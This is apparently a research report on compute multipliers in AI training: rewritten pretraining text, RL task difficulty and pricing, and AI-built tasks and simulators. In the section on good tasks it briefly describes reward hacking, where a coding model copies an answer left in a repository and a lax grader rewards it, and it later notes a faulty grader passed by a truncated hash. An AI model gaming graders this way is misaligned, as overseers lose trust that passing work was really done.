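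Textbooks have done worse than rewritten pages. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on textbooks had a notably higher loss than models trained on web text. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds stayed behind it. For small models and budgets, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%. Niklaus and colleagues tested Cosmopedia, a public collection of model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories. Models trained on it scored 10.33, compared with 11.82 for models trained on well-rated web pages.

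*BeyondWeb* compares Cosmopedia with a much simpler method, in which a model with 8 billion weights summarises web pages. Training text that was half Cosmopedia gave a result of 47.1%, nearly the same as the 46.7% from text that was half summaries. Good web pages repeated twice gave 45.5%. Much of a synthetic textbook's value may therefore come from fitting more information into each token, which a summary does with less compute. The comparison comes from a company that sells rewriting, but it agrees with the other two studies, whose authors have no such product to promote.

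### The cost of writing the text

None of the multipliers so far includes the compute used to rewrite the text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which compares paraphrasing with repeating text, explicitly leaves it out because paraphrasing can happen separately from the training loop. That justifies ignoring the delay, but the developer still has to pay for the chips used for paraphrasing.

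The size of the omission is easy to estimate. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and reading or writing takes about two. If a rewritten page is about as long as the original and the model trains on it once, then

generation compute ÷ training compute = ⅔ × share of rewritten text × (size of rewriter ÷ size of trained model)

If a model with 1 billion weights trains on a mixture that is one third rewritten text, and the rewriter has 7 billion weights, rewriting takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training. Total compute is then 2.6 times the training compute, and the 5–10× speed-up that Kang and colleagues report falls to about 2–4×. For a model with 100 billion weights and the same rewriter and mixture, rewriting takes less than 2% as much compute as training, so nearly all of the speed-up would remain if it held at that size. For the 8-billion-weight models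 in *BeyondWeb*, a rewriter of equal size would add about 27% to the training compute and reduce the 7.7× speed-up to about 6.1×.

Generating text takes a larger share of chip time than of computation, because a model writes one token after another and leaves much of the chip idle. Niklaus and colleagues' 1.7-billion-weight rewriter generated about 9,200 tokens a second on each H100, a leading Nvidia chip. Including the computation needed to read the source pages, that uses around 6% of the chip's peak speed, while large training runs reach about 40%. If Mistral 7B ran no more efficiently, writing the text for the 1-billion-weight model would take about ten times as long as training on it, and the speed-up would disappear. For the 100-billion-weight model, writing the text would add only a tenth to the training time.

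A developer can also spread the compute used for rewriting over many models. Niklaus and colleagues spent about 14,700 GPU-hours on FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens, and anyone can now train on it without repeating that work. They estimate that REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens from a 70-billion-weight rewriter, took about 352,000 GPU-hours. Since small rewriters work well, using one therefore saves a great deal of compute.

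Large developers thus have little reason to worry about how much compute rewriting takes, but it is less clear whether they get the same benefit. Synthetic data looked less favourable when Kang and colleagues extended their curves to larger models with a fixed amount of text than when they extended them to more text. Their largest model had 3 billion weights, and they say the trend still needs checking above 100 billion.

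### When the text runs out

So far the alternative to synthetic text has been more natural text. But a developer that has used up its good text can only repeat it or have a model produce variations. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) simulates this shortage by giving each model about a tenth of the text that would make best use of its compute, so a model with 1.1 billion weights gets 2.2 billion tokens.

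Their method, SynPro, works in rounds:

1. A small rewriter rephrases each document and also turns it into other forms, such as a question about the origin of a research method with its answer.
2. The main model trains on the originals and the rewrites until it stops improving.
3. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the rewriter. It earns a higher reward for text that is well written, faithful to the source and useful to the main model in its current state.
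4. The new rewriter processes the documents again, and the main model continues with the enlarged collection.

After three rounds, the 1.1-billion-weight model trained with SynPro performed as well as if it had trained on 57.4 billion tokens of fresh text. Plain repetition matched only 15.5 billion fresh tokens, so SynPro's result was equivalent to 3.7 times as many. Two filtering methods, which repeated only selected documents, did no better than repeating everything, with results equivalent to 0.9 to 1.0 times as many tokens.

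SynPro's 3.7× is a saving in text, not compute. The whole process took 614 GPU-hours, including 118 to train and run the rewriter. Training on 57.4 billion fresh tokens at the same speed would have taken about 501 GPU-hours, so SynPro used roughly a fifth more chip time. It has no compute multiplier over repetition either, because the model trained on repeated text had stopped improving.

The rewriter could also have passed on knowledge from its own, much larger training set, which would make the gain a form of distillation. Yu and Xiong tested this with a model of 400 million weights. They built a rewriter from a version of the model trained only on the scarce text and a standard set of instructions, and the gain fell only from 5.2× to 4.8×. This is good evidence that a model can get more out of its text without a stronger teacher, although outside models still graded the rewrites.

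Developers also use rewriting to train much larger models. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a trillion-weight model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to *kimi K2*, a summary of the design, Moonshot rewrote long documents piece by piece, varied the style and point of view, and checked that the meaning was preserved. Repeating the original text gave 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while using ten different rewrites gave 28.9%. These are the developer's own figures for one benchmark, and they don't show how much more compute it would have taken to get the same improvement without rewriting.

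Some kinds of synthetic data don't beat natural text at equal compute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) examines a first stage of training on non-language sequences, such as nested brackets. This stage helped when it was added on top of a fixed budget for training on 50 or 100 million tokens of text. When total compute was held equal, it never beat training on natural text, even when that text had to be repeated. A gain measured against no extra training may therefore be a poor reason to use synthetic data.

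### Data or algorithm?

Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning method have saved less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. For nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, he guesses that better data saved 8×, learning algorithms 5× and engineering optimisations 2.5×, on top of cheaper hardware. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat was trained on the educational version of FineWeb.

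Byrnes's guesses are close to the results of the September 2026 experiment. His estimate of eight times over seven years is about 1.35× a year, compared with 1.51× in the experiment, and his estimate for algorithms is 30% a year, compared with 24%. The agreement is only mild support, because Byrnes chose his numbers to add up to a known total, and both comparisons involve small models and similar tests.

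Some readers disputed the categories. One replied to Byrnes that synthetic data should count as an algorithmic improvement, because better algorithms produce it. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, and said no one would credit its success to a better collection of games. Another had always assumed that compute multipliers included data, because an algorithm had filtered the educational version of FineWeb. The first reader added that reinforcement learning tasks would be worthless without the algorithm that learns from them, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them.

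Byrnes answered that the distinction matters because people use published rates of progress in forecasts. Some of those rates come from loss on a fixed body of text, and he thinks better training data improves that loss only slightly. If so, those rates leave out most of the gain from data. But Kang and colleagues measured loss this way and found a 5–10× speed-up, so at least one kind of data improvement can have a large effect on that loss.

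The question is hard to settle by comparing finished models. For example, a reader noted that Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, reached the same HellaSwag scores as two model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, and took this as a sign of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had also trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books. Since both the algorithms and the data differed, it is impossible to tell from the scores which mattered more.

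A 2× saving is worth the same to a developer deciding what to buy, whether it is credited to algorithms or to data. But a forecaster who estimates separate rates of progress for the two has to avoid counting better rewriting methods in both.

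## How task quality changes what reinforcement learning compute buys

Better text lets a developer pretrain a model with less compute, and better tasks can do the same for RL. This is partly because fewer attempts go into groups where every attempt gets the same score, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

### What makes a task good

The people Barber and Denain consulted cared most that the grader give a high score only if the model has done the task. In coding tasks, for example, a model may find the answer in a later version of the repository that the developer forgot to remove. If the grader gives a high score for copying that answer, training makes the model more likely to cheat this way.

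Each task also needs to be suitably difficult, and the set needs a suitable range. One researcher wanted a "smooth gradient" of difficulty, and another interviewee described a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. As the model learns from the easier tasks, it begins to solve some of those it used to fail every time.

Training tasks should vary, because a model that practises only one kind of problem may improve only at that kind. But they should also share skills, so that practice on one helps with others. For example, office tasks might cover many companies and documents while repeatedly requiring the model to find a figure, check it and enter it in a spreadsheet.

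### The arithmetic of difficulty

If a model's pass rate on a task is p, its chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 64 attempts, this is about 73% at a pass rate of 2%, but only 6% at 0.1%. If attempts are made in groups of 64, a developer would need about 90 attempts on average to get a group with at least one success at the 2% pass rate, and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

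The model also learns more from a group of attempts that mixes successes and failures. If each attempt scores 0 or 1 and succeeds with probability p, the variance of the score is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026), a paper on choosing training problems, gives this as a reason to favour tasks that the model solves about half the time. The algorithm learns by comparing good attempts with bad ones, and a group of n attempts contains on average n(n − 1)p(1 − p) pairs of one success and one failure, which is also highest when p is 50%.

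| Pass rate | Chance that 64 attempts include both successes and failures | Variance | Average number of success–failure pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.001 | 4 |
| 2% | 73% | 0.020 | 79 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.090 | 363 |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | 0.250 | 1,008 |
| 98% | 73% | 0.020 | 79 |

GRPO partly makes up for the shortage of pairs by giving rare successes more weight. The variance also doesn't measure the value of what the model learns. Tasks with pass rates of 2% and 98% have the same variance, but the 2% task can teach the model something it mostly cannot do yet.

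### Informative attempts as a compute multiplier

Suppose that only 20% of a model's attempts belong to groups with mixed scores, and that better tasks raise this share to 60%. The developer then needs a third as many attempts to get the same number of informative ones. In this simple case,

compute multiplier = new share of informative attempts ÷ old share

The formula assumes that all attempts cost the same, that finding the better tasks costs nothing, and that all informative attempts are equally useful.

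Selecting tasks that give a learning signal could save a lot of compute. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that only about 20% of tasks gave a signal when two small models learned to use tools, so perfect selection could reduce compute by up to 5×. In *HybridResearcher* (2026), which describes an agent for research questions, selecting tasks raised the share of informative groups from 38% to 71%, a multiplier of about 1.9 by the formula. With the same training recipe, the agent scored 27.2% when trained on the selected tasks and 21.0% when trained on the full pool of 21,000. Some of that gain may have come from removing faulty tasks.

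Developers can also predict which tasks will be uninformative and skip them. One method, GRESO, makes these predictions from the model's past scores on each task. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports that GRESO needed up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts without losing quality. The saving in total compute is smaller, because updating the weights also takes compute.

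In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) tested how the difficulty of training problems affects a model's improvement. They trained three models on a tenth of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, keeping the number of problems, attempts and updates the same. Training on the problems that each model failed most often raised its score by 34 to 39 points, compared with 3 to 15 points for the easiest problems. For the smallest model, 34% of training steps on the hard problems gave a learning signal, compared with 4% on the easy ones.

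But a developer is unlikely to choose the easiest problems on purpose. A random tenth raised scores by 29 to 36 points, and choosing the hardest tenth instead added only 1 to 5 points more. How hard the hardest problems are also depends on the set. Those in a grade-school set may be just difficult enough for these models, while those in a set of research problems might be impossible.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found even smaller savings in a more tightly controlled experiment, reported in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and let each method generate the same number of tokens, including those in discarded attempts. Before each update, a small predictor estimated the model's chance of solving each of 24 mathematics problems. The model then trained on the six with predictions closest to 50%, plus two chosen at random.

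This selection clearly helped two of the six small models on the main set of problems, by 1.7 and 0.8 points. Both reached the baseline's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens, a multiplier of about 1.3. The multiplier was only 1.15 to 1.18 when measured in training time, including the time for predictions. In a longer run with the model that had gained most, the lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5, too small to distinguish from zero. Doubling that model's learning rate without selection worked just as well.

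The results also suggest that some informative attempts are more useful than others. Selection raised the share of informative groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting with the standard learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of them. Selection helped mainly when the model was failing most of the candidate problems, so choosing problems with a predicted success rate near 50% meant choosing easier ones. Aiming for 25% instead eliminated the gain. An increase from 4% to 34% may therefore matter a lot, while a further increase adds little.

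DAPO's method of sampling extra problems and discarding the uninformative ones also looks worse when every token is counted. Singh and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 1.8 points for the same total number of tokens, because the model had already used tokens on the problems it discarded. Predicting difficulty beforehand avoids most of that waste.

More detailed grading can also use a lot of compute. The same experimenters tested a grader that scored separate parts of a solution by having the model finish it several times from each of five places. After the same number of updates, the model trained with this grader led by 1.5 points. But the extra completions used 91% of all tokens, and at an equal token budget the model finished 14.3 points behind. The experiments were limited to models with at most 4 billion weights and to short mathematics answers. Avoiding a useless attempt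 should save more compute when each attempt involves hours of office work.

### More environments or more steps

Once a model has learned most of what it can from its tasks, a developer can train for longer on the same tasks or add new kinds. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) compared these two options. They wrote 400 environments by hand, each a program that generates an unlimited number of problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a sudoku, and checks the answers. When the model solves 90% of an environment's hardest current problems, the program adds harder ones.

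ProRL-1.5B-v2, an open model, had already been trained with RL for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems and had almost stopped improving. Another 1,100 GPU-hours in the 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, while 3,600 more GPU-hours on the original problems raised it by 0.49. The new environments therefore had a multiplier of at least 3.3. The true figure could be much higher, or undefined if the original problems could never have produced the larger gain.

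Smaller experiments separate the effects of variety and difficulty. With the same training setup, models that trained in 256 environments did better on 50 unfamiliar ones than models that trained in 16, 4 or 1. Since even one environment could generate unlimited problems, the gain came from variety rather than quantity. Adjusting the difficulty also helped, because the model eventually solved every problem in a fixed, easy range and stopped learning, while a very wide range had too few problems at the right level.

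But adding environments can also make a model worse. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to act on images, using up to 200 environments and a fixed compute budget. Performance did not rise steadily as they added environments. They chose 30 that covered many skills, overlapped little and did not push the model's weights in opposing directions. On unfamiliar environments that took several turns, their 4-billion-weight model scored 9.5 before training, 8.3 after training in all 200, and 12.2 after training in the chosen 30. Training in 30 picked at random from every category gave a score of 7.1, so the improvement came from the choice of environments rather than their number.

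The conflicts arose mostly with images. In a separate comparison, training one model in several environments together lowered average performance by 10.7% compared with training a separate model for each. With text in place of the images, the loss was only 1.3%, which may explain why adding environments worked better in *RLVE*. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their budget may have been too small to train fully in every environment, so the larger collection might do better with more compute.

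In most other experiments, variety helped, with diminishing returns. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with nearly 2,000, but progress slowed after 500. If training also ran longer with the larger collections, some of the rise came from extra compute. *CUA-Gym* (2026) kept the amount of data fixed and found a modest gain from more environments, although its models learned from a teacher's attempts rather than by RL. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds with training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. Training on the synthetic set gave better results on unfamiliar mathematics tests and increased the number of coding problems solved at least once in ten tries.

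However, a developer does not need a new problem for every attempt. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that when problems were scarce, the total amount of training mattered more than the number of different problems, and moderate repetition worked well. This is consistent with the results on variety, since a developer can repeat problems and still cover many kinds.

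### Faster learning or a higher ceiling

To tell whether a change saves compute or lets the model reach a higher score, a developer needs the whole training curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-shaped curves to RL runs in a project that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ compute)^B)

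C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If an old and a new training method have the same starting score, ceiling and B, the compute multiplier at every score is the old method's C_mid divided by the new method's.

If two methods have different ceilings, the compute multiplier between them depends on the score at which they are compared. Suppose both start at 20% with B equal to 1 and the same C_mid, but one has a ceiling of 52% and the other 61%. The method with the higher ceiling has a multiplier of 1.75 at a score of 40%, and 5.5 at 50%. There is no multiplier at 52% or above, because the other method can't reach those scores with any amount of compute.

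In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, task selection mostly affected how fast the model learned. They tried ignoring groups of attempts that all received the same score, and permanently removing problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. Each change raised the estimated performance ceiling when they tested it alone, but leaving either one out of their complete recipe had little effect on the ceiling and mainly slowed learning. Longer attempts, larger batches and a larger model did raise the ceiling. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with one-sixth of the RL compute.

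Better tasks may still raise the ceiling. The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and most of the experiments used one set of 53,000 mathematics problems. In *RLVE*, a model that had nearly stopped improving began to improve again when it was trained in new environments, which suggests that new kinds of task can raise the ceiling.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that performance levels off only late in training, after most runs have stopped, which makes the ceiling hard to measure. Before that point, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the results about as well as an S-curve, so a short run may not show whether a new set of tasks has raised the ceiling or only sped up learning. In mathematics, forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute already used, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

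The set of problems also limits how much compute a developer can use well. For *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a fixed number of attempts. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. With 6,000 problems of moderate difficulty, up to 512 attempts each were worthwhile. With only 500 problems, the limit was 256, and beyond that the model overfit, improving on its training problems while getting worse on others. The limit was also lower for hard problems, because many of the extra attempts went to problems the model never solved.

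The same experiments support using a mix of difficulties. A model trained only on problems it had failed in all 128 initial attempts became much worse at easier ones. Making half the problems moderately easy largely prevented this, though the model did slightly worse on the hard problems. Adding very easy problems brought no further benefit.

### How much a better task is worth

If poor tasks waste compute, a developer should be willing to pay for better ones. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much compute a developer would soon use on each task:

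500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 uses of the task = $2,400

An essay on the website of Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, argued that it makes little sense to spend $2,400 training on a task that cost $100. It predicted that within about a year, laboratories would choose quality over quantity and spend a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. Mechanize benefits if laboratories accept this argument, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs there.

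Several of the numbers are uncertain. The figure of 500,000 tokens per attempt assumes fivefold growth in a year, from around 100,000 for recent tasks. At 100,000 tokens, the total is $480 per task, which is why Erdil and colleagues considered spending much less than $500 inefficient even in 2025. The $15 is what xAI charged customers for output from Grok 4. That price is a developer's true cost only if it could otherwise have sold the computing time at that price. If it has spare chips, training costs it less.

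The argument also depends on data and compute being complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. This is plausible, and the experiments on saturated or badly matched problems support it, but it doesn't imply that a developer should spend equally on both. Suppose that a 1% increase in spending on tasks improves the model only a ninth as much as a 1% increase in compute, and that this ratio stays constant. The best split is then one dollar for tasks to nine for compute, or about $267 for a task that uses $2,400 of compute. To justify paying more, the developer would need evidence that the extra quality improves the model enough.

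Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated a lower compute cost of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's 64 attempts and five uses make 320 attempts, which is within his range, so the two estimates differ mainly in the cost per attempt, which is $7.50 in Mechanize's estimate.

In the comments on his essay, Greenblatt said that many training tasks are smaller, and that the API prices companies charge outside users could easily be three times what the compute costs. Correcting only for the price would reduce $2,400 to $800, which is within his range. He also expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute, because buying more chips is easier than quickly producing many more good tasks. He agreed that some excellent tasks could justify Mechanize's price, but thought it was at least ten times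 too high for the average task.

### What developers pay

Several people told Barber and Denain that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 in early 2026, below Mechanize's forecast of $2,400. Especially complex software tasks could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Barber and Denain cite the forecast for comparison, but it is not independent evidence of what laboratories spend on compute.

These prices date from about halfway through the forecast's year, so they don't show whether it came true by August 2026. They are closer to the $500 that Mechanize recommended in 2025 than to the few thousand dollars it predicted. Foody's figure of 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor gives another rough check. At $200 to $2,000 each, Mercor's tasks alone would cost $120 million to $1.2 billion a year. At $3,000 each, they would cost $1.8 billion. Laboratories may pay $3,000 for their best tasks, but that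 seems high as an average.

Environments are often a separate expense. A copy of an ordinary website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee put the price of a detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. Contracts were often worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a quarter. Laboratories paid four to five times as much for exclusive use as for material the supplier could also sell to others.

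Total spending on environments was large, but much less than spending on compute. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. The comparison is only rough, because the figures are for different companies and the second covers much more than RL.

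According to Redwood Research's essay, $1 billion could buy a million tasks at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. But developers often make many similar tasks at once, so a task's price can be a poor guide to its quality. In *RLVE*, experts had to design each environment carefully, but the environment could then generate more problems at almost no cost. AI labour could lower the cost further if it can also do the design.

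## How AI systems build tasks and environments from existing material

A *constructed task* is one that a developer builds before training from material outside the model being trained, such as code repositories, documents or existing software. The prompt and the grader then stay fixed while the model trains. In some fields, AI can now do most of the building, often for a few cents or dollars per task, while laboratories were paying $200 to $2,000 for a typical task in early 2026. These prices are not directly comparable, since a cheap task is valuable only if it works and the model can learn from it. The best-documented pipelines turn past software fixes into repair tasks, invent small applications, or rewrite slow simulators to run faster.

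### Repair tasks from GitHub

Software repair is a convenient place to start because programmers have already done much of the work. On GitHub, programmers propose changes as pull requests, which a project's maintainers merge if they approve. A merged fix provides both the faulty code and a known solution. To turn this into a task, a developer still needs a working installation of the program, tests that detect the fix, and a description of the problem that doesn't give away the answer.

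In 2024 this took a lot of human effort. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes a set of 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories, which took about 200 hours of human work, or five minutes per task, mostly because people configured each installation by hand. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, automated the process with a system called Scale-SWE, which divides it among three AI agents:

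1. The environment builder starts in a container with a copy of the repository. It reads the installation instructions, installs the packages the program needs and runs the existing tests until they pass. It may not edit the program's own files to get around an error.
2. The test writer reads the merged change and writes between two and ten tests. It runs them on the code from before and after the change, and rewrites any that don't fail before and pass after. If the programmers wrote suitable tests themselves, the system uses those.
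3. The problem writer drafts a bug report from the point of view of a user who has just run into the fault. It sees the tests, because they may call a function by a name that no one could guess, and the report then has to mention that name.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the bug reports, since it revealed less of the solution than other models in trials. DeepSeek models did the rest.

The system began with 6 million merged pull requests from 5,200 Python repositories. A language model removed trivial ones, such as spelling corrections, which left about 1 million, and 100,000 of those became tasks. To save compute, Zhao and colleagues built installations for at most ten pull requests per repository. They tried each of the others in the existing container closest to it in the project's history and dropped those that didn't run there, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the agents failed.

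An automatic check kept only the tasks whose new tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the programmer's fix, and whose older tests passed on both. A script also deleted the later history of the repository so that a model couldn't look up the answer. Four doctoral students then examined 100 randomly chosen tasks and found 94 valid. With a sample of that size, the true share of faulty tasks could plausibly be from 3% to 12%, or 3,000 to 12,000 tasks in the whole set. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes a faulty task in which the bug report asked for a check of a commit hash, the long code that identifies a version of a program, but the first seven characters were enough to pass the test.

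Zhao and colleagues don't give the cost. At the 2024 rate, 100,000 tasks would have taken more than 8,000 hours of human work. The actual total would probably have been higher, because every new repository has its own installation problems.

They tested the tasks by distillation rather than RL. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt 25,000 of the tasks five times each, then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to imitate the 71,498 attempts that passed. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair problems, rose from 22% to 64%. None of the training tasks came from the benchmark's repositories. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 73.1%, so much of the gain may come from its skill rather than the quality of the tasks.

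A comparison with other task sets is more informative. With the same teacher and procedure, the smaller model reached 54.8% when trained on the hand-configured 2024 set and 54.6% when trained on SWE-smith, a much larger synthetic set. Zhao and colleagues conclude that real tasks are more useful than artificial ones. They may be right, but their set also draws on 5,200 repositories, compared with 11 and 128 for the others, so its advantage could come from variety. The 2024 set was also too small to yield more than about 12,000 attempts.

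*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) covers more programming languages and gets many more tasks by using the text of the pull request as the problem description for part of its collection. Zhao and colleagues avoided this because programmers usually write that text after fixing the fault, so it may describe the solution.

### Applications that never existed

Most office software has no public archive of solved tasks. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore used GPT-5 to generate both the software and the tasks. The pipeline, Agent World Model, started with only the names of 100 popular websites, and GPT-5 generated the rest from what it had learned in training about how such services work. The tasks still count as constructed because they were used to train much smaller Qwen3 models, which had no part in writing them.

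GPT-5 described 1,000 applications, such as an online shop, in which users create, change and delete records. It wrote ten tasks for each application before building it, so that the software would contain whatever the tasks required. It then designed a database, filled it with sample records, and wrote the tools a model would use to read and change them. When code failed to run, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times. The applications have about 35 tools and 2,000 lines of code on average.

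The grader compares the database before and after the model attempts a task. If the task is to cancel an order, for example, a program checks whether the order's status has changed. GPT-5 then reads the result and the record of the model's actions, and gives 1 point for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues added this judge because a bug in the application can make a correct attempt look like a failure. On τ²-bench, a test of customer service in retail, telecoms and air travel, their 8-billion-weight model scored 33.5% after training with both the program and the judge, 29.6% with the program alone and 26.4% with the judge alone, which was no better than without training.

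Few of these tasks failed the checks, because the pipeline accepted errors in up to 10% of items at each stage. When two language models inspected 100 of the applications, one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Most of the bugs were minor, such as a failure to handle an empty input, but the models rated 12–14% of the tasks as blocked. Between 24% and 28% of the tasks were never solved during training, and it is hard to tell which of these were difficult and which were impossible, because there is no human solution to prove that a task can be done.

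Generation cost about $57 per 100 samples. If each sample is one application, the 1,000 applications cost roughly $570.

In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) spent more on testing. Their pipeline infers applications from existing collections of tool-use tasks, and a language model writes each one as a Python program. A second model, which can't see the code, then makes 100 calls to the application's tools, some of them deliberately invalid, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. A third model reads the code and the results and judges whether the program behaved correctly. The pipeline discards applications that pass less than 85% of the time. The remaining 191 cost about $1 each, three quarters of it for this test, and their roughly 7,000 tasks cost 6 cents each. Small programs grade each task by checking the final state, and the score is the share of checks that pass.

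This testing doesn't seem to have made the tasks more reliable. The same inspectors that found 12–14% of Agent World Model's tasks blocked found 47–57% of EnvScaler's blocked. A task can be impossible even when every tool works on its own, for instance because a record it needs is missing. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison, so they had an interest in the result, but both inspectors found a large gap in the same direction.

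### Whether the gains hold up elsewhere

Wang and colleagues trained their models with RL alone, using 3,315 tasks in 526 of the applications. Song and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate about 9,000 attempts by a larger Qwen3 model, then used RL in 51 further applications. Both groups reported large gains on benchmarks they had not used for training. *Agent-World* later tested both 8-billion-weight models in its own set-up. The table compares those results with Wang and colleagues' tests of the same models. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, measures how well a model calls tools.

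| Training of Qwen3-8B | BFCL, tested by Wang and colleagues | BFCL, tested in *Agent-World* | τ²-bench, tested by Wang and colleagues | τ²-bench, tested in *Agent-World* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 53.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 | 26.2 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 47.6 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

The results on τ²-bench agree closely, and both kinds of training clearly helped. The results on BFCL contradict each other, and the two groups' use of different versions of the benchmark doesn't fully explain why. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the model had to make every call through two general-purpose tools, one for listing the available tools and one for using them. It scored 59.6% on a category of simple calls before training and 80.4% after. In *Agent-World*, the model scored 90.2% in that category both before and after the same training. The training may therefore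 have taught the model mainly to cope with an unfamiliar interface. *Agent-World* isn't a neutral source either, because it promotes a rival method, but its tests did confirm most of EnvScaler's gain on tasks that take several turns.

Agent World Model also helped most on the easiest problems. BFCL scores rose by 26.7 points on problems that needed the fewest tool calls and by 1.1 points on those that needed the most.

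Song and colleagues tested whether a model has to practise in applications that resemble those in the test, BFCL. They trained one model on the half of their applications most similar to BFCL and another on the rest. The two scored almost the same, well above the untrained model, which suggests they had learned something general about using tools.

It is less clear whether the gains extend to other kinds of work. In *Agent-World*'s tests, the EnvScaler model did worse than the original Qwen3 on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 1.0, a test of command-line work. *Agent-World*'s own 8-billion-weight model improved on both, and on web research. *Agent-World*'s 1,978 environments contain real data that an AI research agent collected from the web, which may have made the practice more realistic. But before RL, this model also imitated 40,000 attempts by a much stronger ByteDance model,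 and it could have learned coding and research skills from those.

The benefit of adding environments also depends on the method. Wang and colleagues found that RL in 10 applications made their model much worse, probably because it adapted too closely to them. Training in 100 improved it substantially, and training in 526 improved it more. Song and colleagues, who used imitation, got the largest improvement from the first 20 applications and slower progress after that. In *Agent-World*, progress slowed after 500 environments, but half of the 20-point rise in the average came from one of the four tests, web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The slowdown in that average may therefore be a poor guide to when other skills stop improving.

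### Faster copies of existing simulators

AI systems can also improve an environment that already exists. In conventional RL, where a small neural network learns to play a game or control a robot, the simulator often takes 50–90% of the training time. Engineers have spent months rewriting such simulators by hand to run on graphics chips. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash for this work. The model wrote all the code, while people supplied the original simulator or the rules of the game and designed the tests.

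Speed is worthless if the copy behaves differently, and even a small error can add up over thousands of steps. The agent therefore had to pass four levels of checks and repair its code after each failure:

1. Each part of the simulator works on its own.
2. The parts work together.
3. Both versions produce the same results over 100 complete games when they receive the same actions and random numbers.
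4. A network trained in one version performs equally well in the other.

The early checks matter most when the simulator is complex. In one experiment, an agent tried to copy HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and could check its work only by comparing complete games. It failed after 42 attempts because it couldn't tell from a wrong final result which equation was at fault. With tests of the separate parts, it found errors such as a force with the wrong sign and finished in five attempts.

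| Simulator | Cost | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | $0.05 | 42× |
| Game Boy emulator | $0.43 | 1.5× |
| HalfCheetah | $3.26 | 1.04× over Google's hand-optimised version |
| Pokémon card game | $4.98 | 6.6× |
| Pokémon battle simulator | about $6 | 22,000× |

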